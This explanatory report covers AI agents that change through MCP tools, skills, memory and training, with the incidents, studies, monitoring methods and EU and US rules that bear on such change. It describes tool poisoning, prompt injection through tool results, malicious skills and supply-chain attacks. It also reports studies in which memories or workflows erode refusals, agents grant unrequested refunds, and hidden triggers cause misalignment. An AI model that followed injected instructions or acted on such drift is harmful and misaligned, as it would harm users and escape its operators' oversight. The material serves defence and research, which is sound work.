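Installing a tool, plugin or skill can add a description to the model's context, code that runs on the user's or the publisher's computer, and permissions, such as access to a mailbox or a payment account. Plugins and extensions are add-ons for the program around the model and often bundle tools or skills.

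### The Model Context Protocol

If the shop wants its assistant to book parcel collections, the manager could install a tool that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic introduced MCP in late 2024, and it is now a common standard for connecting models to outside software. In MCP, a server is a program that offers tools, and a client is the software around the model that uses them. In July 2026, the MCP project counted nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main programming kits.

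The manager finds the courier's server in a registry, a public catalogue of packages to download and addresses of remote services. Once the manager agrees to install it, the client requests the server's list of tools. For each tool, the server supplies a name, a description and an input schema, which specifies the arguments the tool accepts. The courier's tool might be called "book_collection" and accept an address and a date. The client puts this information into the context so the model can decide when to use the tool.

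When a parcel is ready, the model writes a call with an address and a date, and the client sends it to the server. The Model Context Protocol's specification, *Tools* (2026), recommends, but doesn't require, that a person always be able to refuse a call, and that clients show the arguments to the user and log calls for audit. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examines 1,723 applications and notes that their developers have no shared conventions for human oversight.

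The server's response goes back into the model's context. It may include text from strangers, such as a note that a recipient added to a delivery, so even a non-malicious tool can expose the model to prompt injection.

Later, the publisher may add a tool or rewrite a description. The server can then notify clients that its tool list has changed, and they can fetch the new one. But if the courier rewrites the code behind "book_collection" without changing the tool's name, description or arguments, the list stays the same, so there is no list change to notify clients about.

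### Skills

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes a skill as a folder containing a file named SKILL.md. When the agent starts, it loads the name and description of every installed skill. It reads a skill's full instructions when they are relevant to a task, and may then open other files in the folder or run scripts.

A skill for handling returns might contain a page of instructions and a script that calculates refunds. A reviewer who reads only the page won't know what the script does. *SkillScreen* (2026), a detector for malicious skills, has the same limitation because it scores only the written instructions. The code matters because skills run on the user's computer with all of the user's privileges, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. The refund script could therefore read the user's private files, even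 though it doesn't need them to calculate refunds.

### Why one approval may not cover later behaviour

A person who approves "book_collection" sees its name and description as they are at that moment. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the official MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 that had published more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or remote address, and 40.6% had made at least one such change while keeping every identifier the same. Most of these servers had rewritten a description, which is often harmless, but 370 had moved their remote service to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of the moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. Among servers that changed at all, the median time to the first change was less than a day.

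These figures leave out changes to individual tools, because the registry doesn't record their definitions.

A changed description can also alter how the model uses other tools, because the model reads all the descriptions together. Suppose an update to the courier tool's description adds an instruction to include the customer's phone number in every email about a delivery. The email tool hasn't changed, but the assistant now uses it differently. Researchers call it tool poisoning when an attacker hides instructions in a description. Kraishan's scanner found no overt case among the 14,353 servers whose source code it could examine, though it would miss disguised ones.

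An update can also let the model do more with a tool while every old call still works. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives an example from Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's computer. One version accepted a command and a time limit. The next also let the model choose the shell, the program that interprets the command. A company's rule about which commands are safe in one shell might not work in another.

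Let S be the set of calls that the old version accepts, and S′ the set that the new version accepts. Programmers call an update backward compatible if

S ⊆ S′

meaning that every old call still works. But S′ may also contain calls that nobody has approved. Ameur and colleagues therefore let an approval stand only if

values allowed by S′ ⊆ values allowed by S

for every argument that determines what the tool acts on, where it sends data or how it runs. By default, their rule treats every argument as one of these.

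They applied the rule to 604 releases of 39 public servers. Of 580 compatible changes to tools' arguments, 412 allowed something new, and at least 76 added or widened an argument that carried real authority, such as one that sets where data is sent. Most of the 76 came from a few servers, so the rate elsewhere could be quite different.

The client may not ask for approval again after such a change. Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight clients, programming kits and scanners in September 2026 and found none that asked again, though they couldn't determine what Claude Desktop and Cursor do. Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, ties approvals to the tool's name, so they still apply after the change.

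Approving tools one at a time misses dangerous combinations. A tool that reads private email, one that opens web pages and one that sends messages may each be acceptable alone, but together they could let instructions on a web page make the model send the emails to a stranger. A March 2026 post by the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project therefore treats risk as a property of the whole session. MCP has labels such as "read-only" that help a client decide when to ask the user, but each server labels its own tools and may deliberately mislabel them.

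### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, someone published an email tool named postmark-mcp on npm, a public registry of software packages. It impersonated Postmark, an email delivery company. According to Postmark, the publisher built trust over 15 versions, then used version 1.0.16 to secretly send a copy of every email to an outside server. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the malicious version to September 17, two days after the first upload. Koi, the security company that discovered the theft, estimated that the tool was installed about 1,500 times a week. The emails still arrived normally, so the AI assistant using the tool had no sign of a problem.

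No check had stopped a stranger from using Postmark's name, and a review of an earlier version would have found an ordinary email tool.

A user who chooses the right product can still receive a tampered file. On October 29, 2026, Cursor's extension marketplace offered a tampered copy of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for about 11 hours. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), which draws on Cursor's notice, reports that the tampering affected the Windows and macOS builds of two versions. An Anthropic employee said the copies on Anthropic's own channels were safe. *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the extension gathered information about the user's computer and tried to open a hidden connection. The marketplace would probably have caught the tampering if it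 had compared the file with Anthropic's own copy.

Asking the user before each call can also come too late. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes servers that posed as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges and launched data-stealing software before the agent made its first call.

### What pins, hashes and signatures catch

Pinning means naming an exact version to install instead of accepting the latest. A hash shows whether a file has changed, and a signature shows whether someone with the publisher's private key signed it.

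| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned version | An automatic move to a new release | Changes on a remote server or in other packages the tool uses |
| Hash of the description and arguments | Any change to either | New behaviour behind the same text |
| Hash of the code | Any change to the hashed files | Remote services and code the tool downloads later |
| Signature | A file made or altered without the publisher's key | A dishonest publisher or a stolen key |
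| Renewed approval | An unwanted change that another check has found | Undetected changes, and those the user approves without reading |

Many users don't pin versions. *Scanning the Harness* (2026) found that 24.5% of 1,063 coding-agent setups with MCP configuration included a package with no fixed version. But users who pin a package and stay on an old version may miss security fixes, according to *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven* (2025), a study of ordinary software.

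Pinning a tool to one version may not stop its responses from changing. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the same calls to 59 tools from 16 servers over eleven weeks, and seven tools gave different responses even though their version numbers stayed the same. Three were weather tools with legitimate new content. Three others changed after reinstallation because they depended on a package whose version nobody had pinned. The researchers found no evidence of malice.

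*ETDI* (2025) proposes combining signatures, hashes and renewed approval, so that any change to a tool's definition needs a new signed version and the user's consent. This could mean many approval requests. For the servers that Ameur and colleagues studied, asking about every changed definition would have required 2,004 approvals for existing tools, 807 of them for changes to descriptions or titles alone. Asking only when the arguments changed would have required 1,197, and the rule Ameur and colleagues proposed would have required 645. But their rule ignores descriptions, so it would miss the courier tool's instruction about phone numbers. A company could apply the rule to arguments and have someone review changed descriptions separately.

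To detect new behaviour behind an unchanged definition, Chen and colleagues record a trusted tool's answers to test calls and later repeat a random selection. If a change affects a share φ of the possible calls, the chance that m random test calls all miss it is

(1 − φ)ᵐ

A set of 32 test calls would miss a change that affects 5% of calls about 19% of the time. The method always misses a tool that gives the right answer but secretly sends a copy elsewhere. The test calls also have to be harmless, since the shop wouldn't want 32 trial collections.

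The researchers tested the check on an agent whose tools they had replaced with versions that sometimes gave wrong values. Wrong values reached the agent in 15 of 16 tasks without the check and in 9 with it. Every task counted as successful either way, so an operator who monitored only task completion would have missed the wrong values.

### How common harmful tools and skills are

Most weaknesses in MCP servers appear to result from carelessness. Kraishan's scanner reported a serious weakness in 11.1% of 14,353 servers, but a manual check of a sample found that only 56% of the scanner's findings were correct. Kraishan's corrected estimate is about 7.6%, mostly servers that accept network connections without proper authentication. Servers with silent changes had almost three times the odds of a serious finding. A server's popularity was only weak evidence of its safety.

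Estimates of how many skills are suspicious vary widely. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) collected 238,180 skills and compared the marketplaces' own scans. ClawHub flagged 46.8% of its skills as suspicious, Skills.sh 23% and SkillsDirectory 6%. The researchers then checked 2,887 flagged skills against the software projects they came from, and only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. For example, a skill that sends data to an outside service may look alarming until a reviewer sees that the project exists to use that service. An attacker could try to pass this check by publishing a plausible project around a malicious skill.

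Liu and colleagues instead ran suspicious skills in isolated environments. Of 98,380 skills, they confirmed 157 (about 0.16%) as malicious, more than half of them from one attacker. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them. The true number was probably higher, because the researchers ran only the 4,287 skills that matched known patterns, each for up to 60 seconds. Studies like this also miss skills that are no longer available. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), which analysed 31,132 skills, excluded 17.3% of those it first found because their repositories no longer existed.

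Even if only a small share of skills are malicious, they can reach many people. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that the security company Zenity Labs had found attackers copying skills and later adding code that stole credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, although that isn't the number of victims.

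### Registries, app stores and company allow-lists

The official MCP registry checks who owns a publisher's name but leaves code scanning to others. Model Context Protocol's *Moderation Policy* tells users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers, but may miss some. The skill marketplaces did more as of March 2026, according to Holzbauer and colleagues.

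| Catalogue | Where the files are | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Official MCP registry | Other package registries or the publisher's servers | Ownership of the publisher's name |
| ClawHub | ClawHub | Review, a malware scan and a language model's assessment |
| Skills.sh | Outside repositories | Several third-party scanners |
| SkillsDirectory | Outside repositories | Moderation and more than 50 automatic rules |

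Marketplaces show users the scan results as labels. ClawHub was still offering skills that its own scans had flagged, so those scans only warned users.

A marketplace that only links to outside repositories also has less control over later changes. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned repositories that a stranger could have taken over, affecting 121 listed skills. One of these skills had over 1,000 recorded installations.

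Browsers have a stricter rule for updates. Ameur and colleagues point out that a browser disables an extension if its update adds a permission, and their own rule applies the same idea to a tool's arguments.

A company can instead restrict its staff to an allow-list of tools it has reviewed. When the Model Context Protocol project (2025) launched the public registry, it expected companies with strict requirements to build private registries on top of the public one. A company can enforce its list with a gateway, a server that all tool calls pass through. Since the July 2026 version of MCP, calls to remote servers must carry the tool's name in a header, so the gateway can block a tool without reading the whole request.

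If the list of approved tools contains only names, a publisher can change a tool after approval and the gateway will still allow it. Each entry should therefore also include the approved version, hashes of the tool's description and code, and the address of any remote service. If any of these changes, the gateway can block the tool until somebody has reviewed it.

### What uninstalling can't undo

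Uninstalling a tool removes its description from later contexts and stops future calls. The developer of postmark-mcp deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted them. People who had installed it still had to remove their own copies and replace any credentials that might have leaked, The Stack reported, but none of these steps could recover the emails.

If the assistant has booked a collection by mistake, the shop can ask the courier to cancel it, but this is a new action that may cost money or come too late. A purchase may be refundable, but the shop can't undo the disclosure once a customer has read a confidential attachment. Uninstalling the tool also doesn't remove any memories the assistant saved from the tool's output, or anything derived from them. If the tool ran malicious code, it may have installed other programs, so the safest remedy may be to wipe the computer and restore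 a clean backup.

An operator can reduce the damage in advance by giving the assistant tools whose actions are easier to reverse. The assistant could save emails as drafts, move files to a bin instead of deleting them, and hold large payments for a day. Before uninstalling a suspicious tool, the operator should save a copy of its code, description and logs, since the publisher may delete the originals.

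### What to monitor

*MCP-38* (2026) recommends storing a hash of every approved tool definition, alerting users when it changes and keeping an append-only log of changes. The log should contain the full old and new text, because an inspector can't tell from a hash what changed. The operator should also record what each tool may access and who granted that access, and look for tools that can still read the mailbox but haven't been used for months.

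The log should contain the tool's version, the arguments, the result and any approval for each call. A sudden increase in calls, an unfamiliar bank account or a series of payments just below the approval limit would justify a closer look.

A log of the model's tool calls wouldn't show whether a tool did more than the model asked. If the tool runs on the company's own computers, the company can record which addresses it contacts and block all but the expected ones. The company can't see what a remote service does with the data it receives, so the best protection is to send as little as possible.

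The operator should also compare the calls with independent records of their effects. With postmark-mcp, the assistant's log would have listed one recipient for each email, while the delivery service's records would probably have listed two. The shop can check the courier's monthly invoice against the collections its assistant booked.

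## Comparing the routes and finding which one caused a change

By autumn, the shop's email assistant might have newly trained weights, hundreds of saved notes and an updated courier tool. If it then starts giving customers bad answers, the manager needs to know which change to undo. Knowing which kind of change most often does harm would help, but there isn't enough research yet to tell.

### A study of several routes

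In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that change themselves as they work. They use "misevolution" for changes that lead to unintended harm. Their tests covered training, memory, tools and workflows. A workflow is the series of steps in which software combines several answers from a model.

For training, the researchers mainly examined Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model sets itself coding problems and learns from solving them. All four models trained this way became less safe. One small coding model gave safe answers to 70.5% of 400 harmful requests before the training and 63.5% after it. Its refusal rate for requests to write malicious code fell from 31.3% to 0.6%. When the researchers ran the training themselves and tested the models every 10 steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps. The problems and solutions contained nothing harmful,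 which fits the earlier finding that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals.

Memory could have a large effect without any training. A coding agent that used Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open-weight model, worked through three rounds of ordinary programming tasks and wrote down what it had learned. With these lessons in its context, it refused 54.4% of malicious code requests, down from 99.4%, and produced harmful code for 20.6%, up from 0.6%.

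In another memory test, the researchers wrote 40 sets of past experiences in which a bad action had earned good ratings. For example, a customer service agent that had received high scores for giving refunds offered one to a customer who had only asked about the exchange policy. Seven models gave unsafe answers in 71.8% of cases on average, compared with none when they had no memories. In one run, GPT-5 failed 14 of the 40 cases, while Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 39.

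The researchers also simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every 10 rounds. Its safety was stable for 50 rounds but had collapsed by round 60. Between those two tests, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. A monthly check could easily miss a change this abrupt, though the result comes from one simulation with ten test questions.

For tools, the researchers gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. In one pair, the agent wrote a tool for unpacking an archive, then had to unpack one containing a file path that led outside the intended folder. Across eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. Sometimes the tool had a flaw, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks.

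The researchers also hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked six models to turn the projects into tools. Qwen3-235B refused most often, but only for 7.28% of the 371 samples, and GPT-4o refused just one.

Finally, they used software to search for a workflow that would solve more coding problems. The search produced one that generates three answers and chooses among them. With this harmless-looking workflow, the refusal rate for malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. In an example the researchers examined, the choosing step selected the most detailed answer, which was also the most harmful.

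They tried a simple remedy for most of these problems:

| Change | Remedy | Measure | Before the change | After it | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-training | Further safety training | Safe answers | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Coding agent's memory | Telling the agent that memories are only for reference | Refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory of past ratings | The same | Unsafe answers | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
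| Outside tools, Qwen3-235B | Telling the model to refuse unsafe projects | Refusals | – | 7.28% | 69.0% |
| Outside tools, Gemini 2.5 Flash | The same | Refusals | – | 2.70% | 68.5% |
| Workflow | Telling the choosing step to avoid unsafe answers | Refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

Every remedy the researchers tested helped, but none restored the original level of safety in the cases where they had measured it. The reminder about memory didn't reduce the coding agent's success on 50 ordinary programming tasks, so it is probably worth using anyway. For tools that agents write themselves, the researchers proposed a security scan before storage and a second check before reuse, but tested neither.

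### Why these figures don't rank the routes

The 65.5% for tools is a rate of unsafe behaviour, while the 7-point fall in safe answers after self-training is a change in a rate, so comparing them doesn't show that tools are much more dangerous. The tests also used different models and tasks. "Unsafe" covers both carelessness, such as leaving a flaw in a file-unpacking tool, and failure to refuse, such as being willing to write malware.

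Shao and colleagues did compare memory and workflow changes using the same model, Qwen2.5-72B, and the same malicious code requests:

| | Refusals before | Refusals after | Harmful code before | Harmful code after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 46.3% | 11.9% | 53.1% | 75.0% |
| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 54.4% | 83.1% |

They concluded that the model was more susceptible to the workflow change, but even in this fairly controlled comparison, the ranking depends on the measure. Harmful code rose more with the new workflow (28.7 points) than with memory (21.9), while refusals fell more with memory (34.4 points) than with the workflow (30.7). As a proportion of the starting rate, however, refusals fell more with the workflow (85%) than with memory (74%).

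### Newer models

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) repeated the ratings test and both tool tests on 11 models, most of them newer. With the misleading experiences in memory, GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0% to 100% in customer service and from 0% to 50% in medicine, but stayed at 0% in finance. Gemini 3 Pro's rate reached 100% in both customer service and medicine. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in any of the four fields, with or without the memories.

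These results come from about ten cases per field, and they differ from those of the original study. Shao and colleagues saw no unsafe answers without memory, but in the later study, ten of the 11 models gave unsafe answers to 40% to 80% of the sales questions before receiving any memory. The newer models may have behaved differently, or the judging may have been stricter.

In the tool tests, the models reused tools unsafely in 24% to 56% of cases and accepted 82% to 95% of the malicious projects. A safety reminder cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance of malicious projects from 86.19% to 3.14% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 94.99% to 2.68%, but made no real difference to Seed-OSS-36B. In the memory test, a reminder eliminated GPT-5.2's unsafe answers in sales, but its rate of unsafe answers in customer service stayed at 100%. An operator therefore has to test a reminder on the model and task it is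 meant for.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that memories themselves cause the harm. The researchers gave seven models memories of harmless tasks without changing their weights. GPT-4o's rate of carrying out harmful browser tasks rose from 37% to 51%. A longer context can also affect a model, so the researchers then removed the memories and lengthened the agent's instructions by the same amount. The rate was 38%, close to the original 37%. Four other models showed the same pattern in the browser test.

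The memories mostly described how to get things done, and the researchers think this made agents more inclined to act. Agents were less safe when they retrieved more memories at a time. Including memories of refusals made them safer, but they also refused harmless tasks.

*MemEvoBench* (2026) likewise found that unsafe answers became much less common once the researchers removed an agent's accumulated memory.

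Memory doesn't always make an agent less safe. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* also describes agents that spent 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could rewrite their own standing instructions. The researchers gave one agent's rewritten instructions to four models and tried 30 prompt injections on each. The attacks' success rates were 3 to 20 percentage points lower than before. Many popular posts on the network were about security, which probably explains the improvement.

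### The same material in training and in context

A developer can often choose whether to train a model on some material or put the material in its context. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two using facts that no model could have known. One test gave Gemini 1.5 Flash facts about invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". After fine-tuning on sentences that gave the name first, the model was almost never right when matching a description to a name, but it was nearly always right when all the facts were in its context.

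Context had a smaller advantage over training in other tests, and almost none when the model had only one fact about a category and had to infer the rest. Training did as well as context when the researchers first had a model write rephrasings of the facts and inferences from them, then trained on those too.

*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two on artificial languages with known grammars. Fine-tuning was better on strings like those in the training data, and the two did equally well on strings of a different kind, so we can't say that one route always generalizes further. If the shop moves its returns policy from a document into the weights, it should test the new model with questions that approach the policy from several directions, because the model may answer correctly only when a question takes the same form as the training data.

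Fine-tuning a model on bad advice in one subject can make it misbehave in others, and putting examples of bad advice in its context can do the same without changing any weights. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, showed that the effect of examples in the context depends greatly on how they are presented. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of risky financial advice, either as documents to consult or as a series of questions and answers that the model had to continue. On 64 test questions, the rate of misaligned answers was 30 percentage points higher with the question-and-answer version than with the documents. For dangerous advice about extreme sports, the gap was 31.6 points. With the documents, the rate stayed below 1%.

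The financial examples also led to misaligned answers on other subjects. On 35 questions about things like wishes, philosophy and creative writing, the rate was 28.6%, compared with 1.1% for the documents. The question-and-answer layout wasn't the cause by itself, because it had no effect when the answers were labeled as bad examples. But asking the model to continue in the style of the documents raised the rate from 0% to 68.0%.

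The result varies by model. Grok 4.1 had a gap of only 10.9 points with the financial examples, and several other leading models had none.

The misalignment from these examples lasts only while they are in the context. Misalignment from fine-tuning lasts longer, but it may appear in only a few conversations. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. A tester who didn't know about the poisonous fish recipes would probably have passed this model.

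### How a change moves between routes

One piece of information can travel through several routes. For example, the shop's assistant might read a claim on a trade blog that an order number is enough to confirm a customer's identity.

| Step | What it can now affect | What a separate check would find |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant reads the blog | One answer | Ordinary advice, with no instructions to an AI |
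| It saves a note: "An order number confirms identity" | Later answers that load the note | A short, plausible note |
| It writes a skill that changes a delivery address when given an order number | Every address change | Code that calls only approved tools |
| The shop trains a new model on the assistant's successful conversations | Every answer from the new model | Polite conversations with satisfied customers |

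Anyone who finds an order number on a discarded parcel can now redirect someone else's delivery. Each check covered only one step, and no step on its own gave good reason to object. The problem is that a stranger's opinion became the shop's procedure without anyone deciding it should.

In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, an October 2026 survey of 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues argue that researchers should study these movements rather than only individual components. They point out that legitimate information can become unsafe when a system keeps it longer, gives it more authority or applies it more widely than was originally justified. If a method works once, that is evidence that it is useful, but it doesn't give the agent permission to use it everywhere.

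Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested one part of such a chain in *Practice Makes Unsafe*. Their agents completed a mix of malicious and harmless tasks, and software turned the experience into skills. The researchers then cleared everything except the skills and started a new session with only harmless tasks. In one example, a user asks for an automatic step that sends private configuration files to an outside address, and wants it saved as the standard set-up. Much later, someone else asks for the standard set-up and gets one that includes the step that leaks the files.

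All 21 tested combinations of agents and learning methods wrote unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the new session. The other six show why it helps to record each stage, since an unsafe skill does no harm if the agent never retrieves it or doesn't follow it. In a test with one agent, checking skills both when the agent wrote them and when it retrieved them cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%.

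The last step in the shop's example is the hardest to reverse. In their analysis of threats to self-evolving agents, Lin and colleagues note that an operator can undo changes to text but can't precisely roll back a change to the weights. That is too pessimistic if the operator has kept the old checkpoint, because they can restore it. Lin and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop in which false memories influence which training data is chosen, and the resulting model is worse at recognising false memories.

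A company can connect its monitors by extending the source labels on memories to skills and training data. Software could then request approval whenever something from an untrusted source is about to have a wider effect, such as when a note becomes a skill. In the shop, the manager would see a request to turn a blog's advice into the procedure for changing addresses, which is much easier to judge than the note or the code alone. But labelling everything is difficult because agents don't always keep what they learn in one place. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* found that OpenClaw agents stored it in six forms, including notes, log files, skills and edits to program code.

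The order of the clean-up matters too. If the shop restores the old weights but leaves the note in memory, the next round of training may teach the model the same thing again. If it deletes only the note, the updated model may write it again. The shop should pause all learning, correct the information everywhere it is stored, and repeat its tests after learning resumes. Chen and colleagues found little research testing whether a repair lasts once an agent starts learning again.

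### A log for replaying one answer

To find out why the assistant gave a particular answer, an inspector needs to recreate the conditions under which it answered. The log should contain:

| Record | Why the inspector needs it |
|---|---|
| The checkpoint and any adapter, or the model identifier and date if the provider keeps the weights | One product name can cover several sets of weights |
| The exact instructions | A small difference can hide the behaviour |
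| A snapshot of the memory and a list of the entries the software loaded | Someone may have edited or merged the entries since |
| The retrieved passages, in order | The documents or the ranking may have changed |
| The tool descriptions and versions, with every call and result | The publisher may have updated the tool |
| The role of each piece of text, such as document, tool result or earlier answer | The same words can have different effects in different roles |
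| The sampling settings, including the temperature, any random seed and the length limit | They affect which answer the model gives |
| The original answer, and anything a router or filter did | The fault may lie outside the model |

Changing the system prompt can hide the effect of a weight update. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) examined models that had learned to prefer a particular animal through fine-tuning. The preference weakened or disappeared when the system prompt differed from the one used in training, even though the prompts were only a sentence or two about the assistant's name and purpose. An inspector who replays an answer with a tidied-up system prompt could therefore wrongly rule out the weights as the cause.

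It is safest to save the context exactly as the model received it, along with its separate parts so that the inspector can swap them. For example, at every step Mao and colleagues' test system saved the whole skill library, the skills the agent retrieved and any changes to the library, so nobody had to guess which skill had influenced a task.

Customers of a closed model usually can't keep a copy of the weights. Liu and colleagues recorded the date and raw output of each run because a closed model's name doesn't guarantee a fixed checkpoint. If the provider later withdraws or changes the model, that output may be the only evidence left.

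During a replay, the software should use the recorded tool results, because calling the tools again might repeat an action such as sending a payment. The model's answers vary even with a complete log, so the inspector should run the replay many times and measure how often the bad answer appears.

### Working out which change was responsible

Suppose the shop's assistant received new weights and new memories in the same month. The manager has kept the old versions of both and runs the same test questions on all four combinations. In this invented example, the rates of unsafe answers are:

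| | Old memory | New memory |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 2% | 4% |
| New weights | 3% | 30% |

By themselves, the new weights add 1 percentage point and the new memory adds 2. If the effects simply added up, the rate with both would be 2 + 1 + 2 = 5%. It is actually 30%, so the other 25 points come from the interaction between the two changes:

30 − 3 − 4 + 2 = 25

Effects sometimes multiply instead of adding. Here the new weights multiply the original rate by 1.5 and the new memory doubles it, which would give 2% × 1.5 × 2 = 6%. That is still far below 30%, so there is an interaction whether we add the effects or multiply them.

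A manager who tests only some of the combinations in the table could easily blame the wrong change. Restoring the old weights lowers the rate from 30% to 4%, which makes the weights look responsible for 26 points. Restoring the old memory lowers it to 3%, which makes the memory look responsible for 27. Those add up to 53 points, although the total increase was 28. Two teams that had each tested only their own change before release would each have seen a small increase and approved their change, missing the much larger combined effect.

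Restoring either the old weights or the old memory would solve most of the immediate problem, so the manager can pick whichever loses less useful work. The manager could reasonably restore the old memory first and then look for the few notes that interact badly with the new weights.

With 1,000 independent answers for each combination, the 95% margin of error on the interaction is about 3.4 points, so an estimate of 25 points would be convincing. The same number of answers would be too few to reliably distinguish the 1-point effect of the weights from zero. Repeated answers to one question tend to resemble each other, so the manager would learn less from 1,000 answers to 20 questions than from one answer to each of 1,000 questions.

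The comparison also needs a fair substitute for the new memory. If the old memory is much shorter, the difference in length might affect the result. Zhao and colleagues' method of adding neutral text of the same length would rule out length as the cause.

Large interactions also occur in real models. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful answers. On a standard test, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate rose to 22.3% when it was instructed to write each answer as a Python string. The original model's rate with that instruction was 0%. Nearly all of the effect therefore required both the new weights and the instruction, and neither would have looked dangerous if tested separately.

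If five components might have changed, such as the weights, instructions, memory, documents and tools, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations of old and new versions. The manager can start with the failing system and restore each component on its own, which takes five more tests. This can miss a fault that has two sufficient causes, such as a false policy that is in both a memory and a retrieved document. If no single restoration fixes the fault, the manager can restore the components in pairs, which takes at most ten more tests.

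These tests identify what produces the unsafe answers now, but not how it originated. The new model may have written the harmful memories itself, or the shop may have trained it on conversations that those memories had already influenced. Before restoring anything, the manager should follow the provenance records back to the first source. Otherwise the assistant may save the same harmful memories again.

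## What laws and release rules count as a change

Customers have already received the bad answers by the time the shop's manager works out which change caused them. A law could require somebody to check such changes beforehand, but only if its definition of a change covers them. Few current rules mention memories, documents or tools by name.

| Rule | New weights | Memory, documents and tools | Who must act | When |
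|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Covered if the change is unplanned and affects compliance or purpose | Possibly covered on the same terms | Whoever makes the change | New assessment before use, from December 2027 |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Covered for the developer; for others, mainly above a compute threshold | Covered at most through the developer's risk assessments | Usually the developer | Continuing duties, with no approval |
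| US change plans for medical devices | Covered if the plan describes them | Covered if the plan describes them | The manufacturer | Approval of the plan before any change |
| California's SB 53 | Covered if "substantially modified" | Unclear | The developer | Report by the time of release, with no approval |

### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act has detailed rules for high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, mark exams or help run the water supply. Before selling one, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets requirements such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. Answering refund emails isn't a high-risk use, so suppose the shop also buys an assistant that ranks applicants for its jobs.

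Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act as legislators amended it in July. A "substantial modification" is a change after release that meets two conditions:

- The provider didn't foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment.
- It affects the system's compliance with the requirements, or changes the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

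Such a change requires a new conformity assessment. For most of the listed uses, including recruitment, the provider does the assessment itself without outside approval, so the company that wants to release the change also decides whether it passes.

The definition covers changes to the whole AI system, so a new tool or memory could qualify as well as new weights. Suppose the shop's assistant saves the note "Applicants from this agency tend to leave within a year" and starts ranking that agency's applicants lower. The provider could argue that the note is only "input data", which the Act defines as data that a system receives or acquires and uses to produce an output. Retrieved documents fit that definition even better. The shop would then have only the weaker duty of ensuring that the input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. Regulators or courts will probably have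 to decide whether such a note counts as a change to the system or as input data.

For systems that keep learning, the Act doesn't count a change as a substantial modification if the provider decided on it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The instructions for use must list these planned changes too. A provider could plan to retrain the ranking model every month, within stated limits on its error rates, without a new assessment each time. With a vague plan such as "the model will improve with use", an inspector couldn't check whether a particular change was covered.

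Providers of learning systems must also reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. If the assistant ranks the agency's applicants low, the shop will hire fewer of them. The next round of training data will then include fewer examples of successful workers from the agency, and the model may rank its applicants even lower.

High-risk systems must automatically log events throughout their lifetime, including events that help to identify a substantial modification. Providers and the organisations that use their systems must keep the logs they control for as long as suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months could be too short for a system with persistent memory, because a note saved in January might lead to a rejection in September, after the log of the note's source has been deleted. Keeping the logs longer would help an investigator,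 but it would worsen the conflict between erasing data and preserving an audit history.

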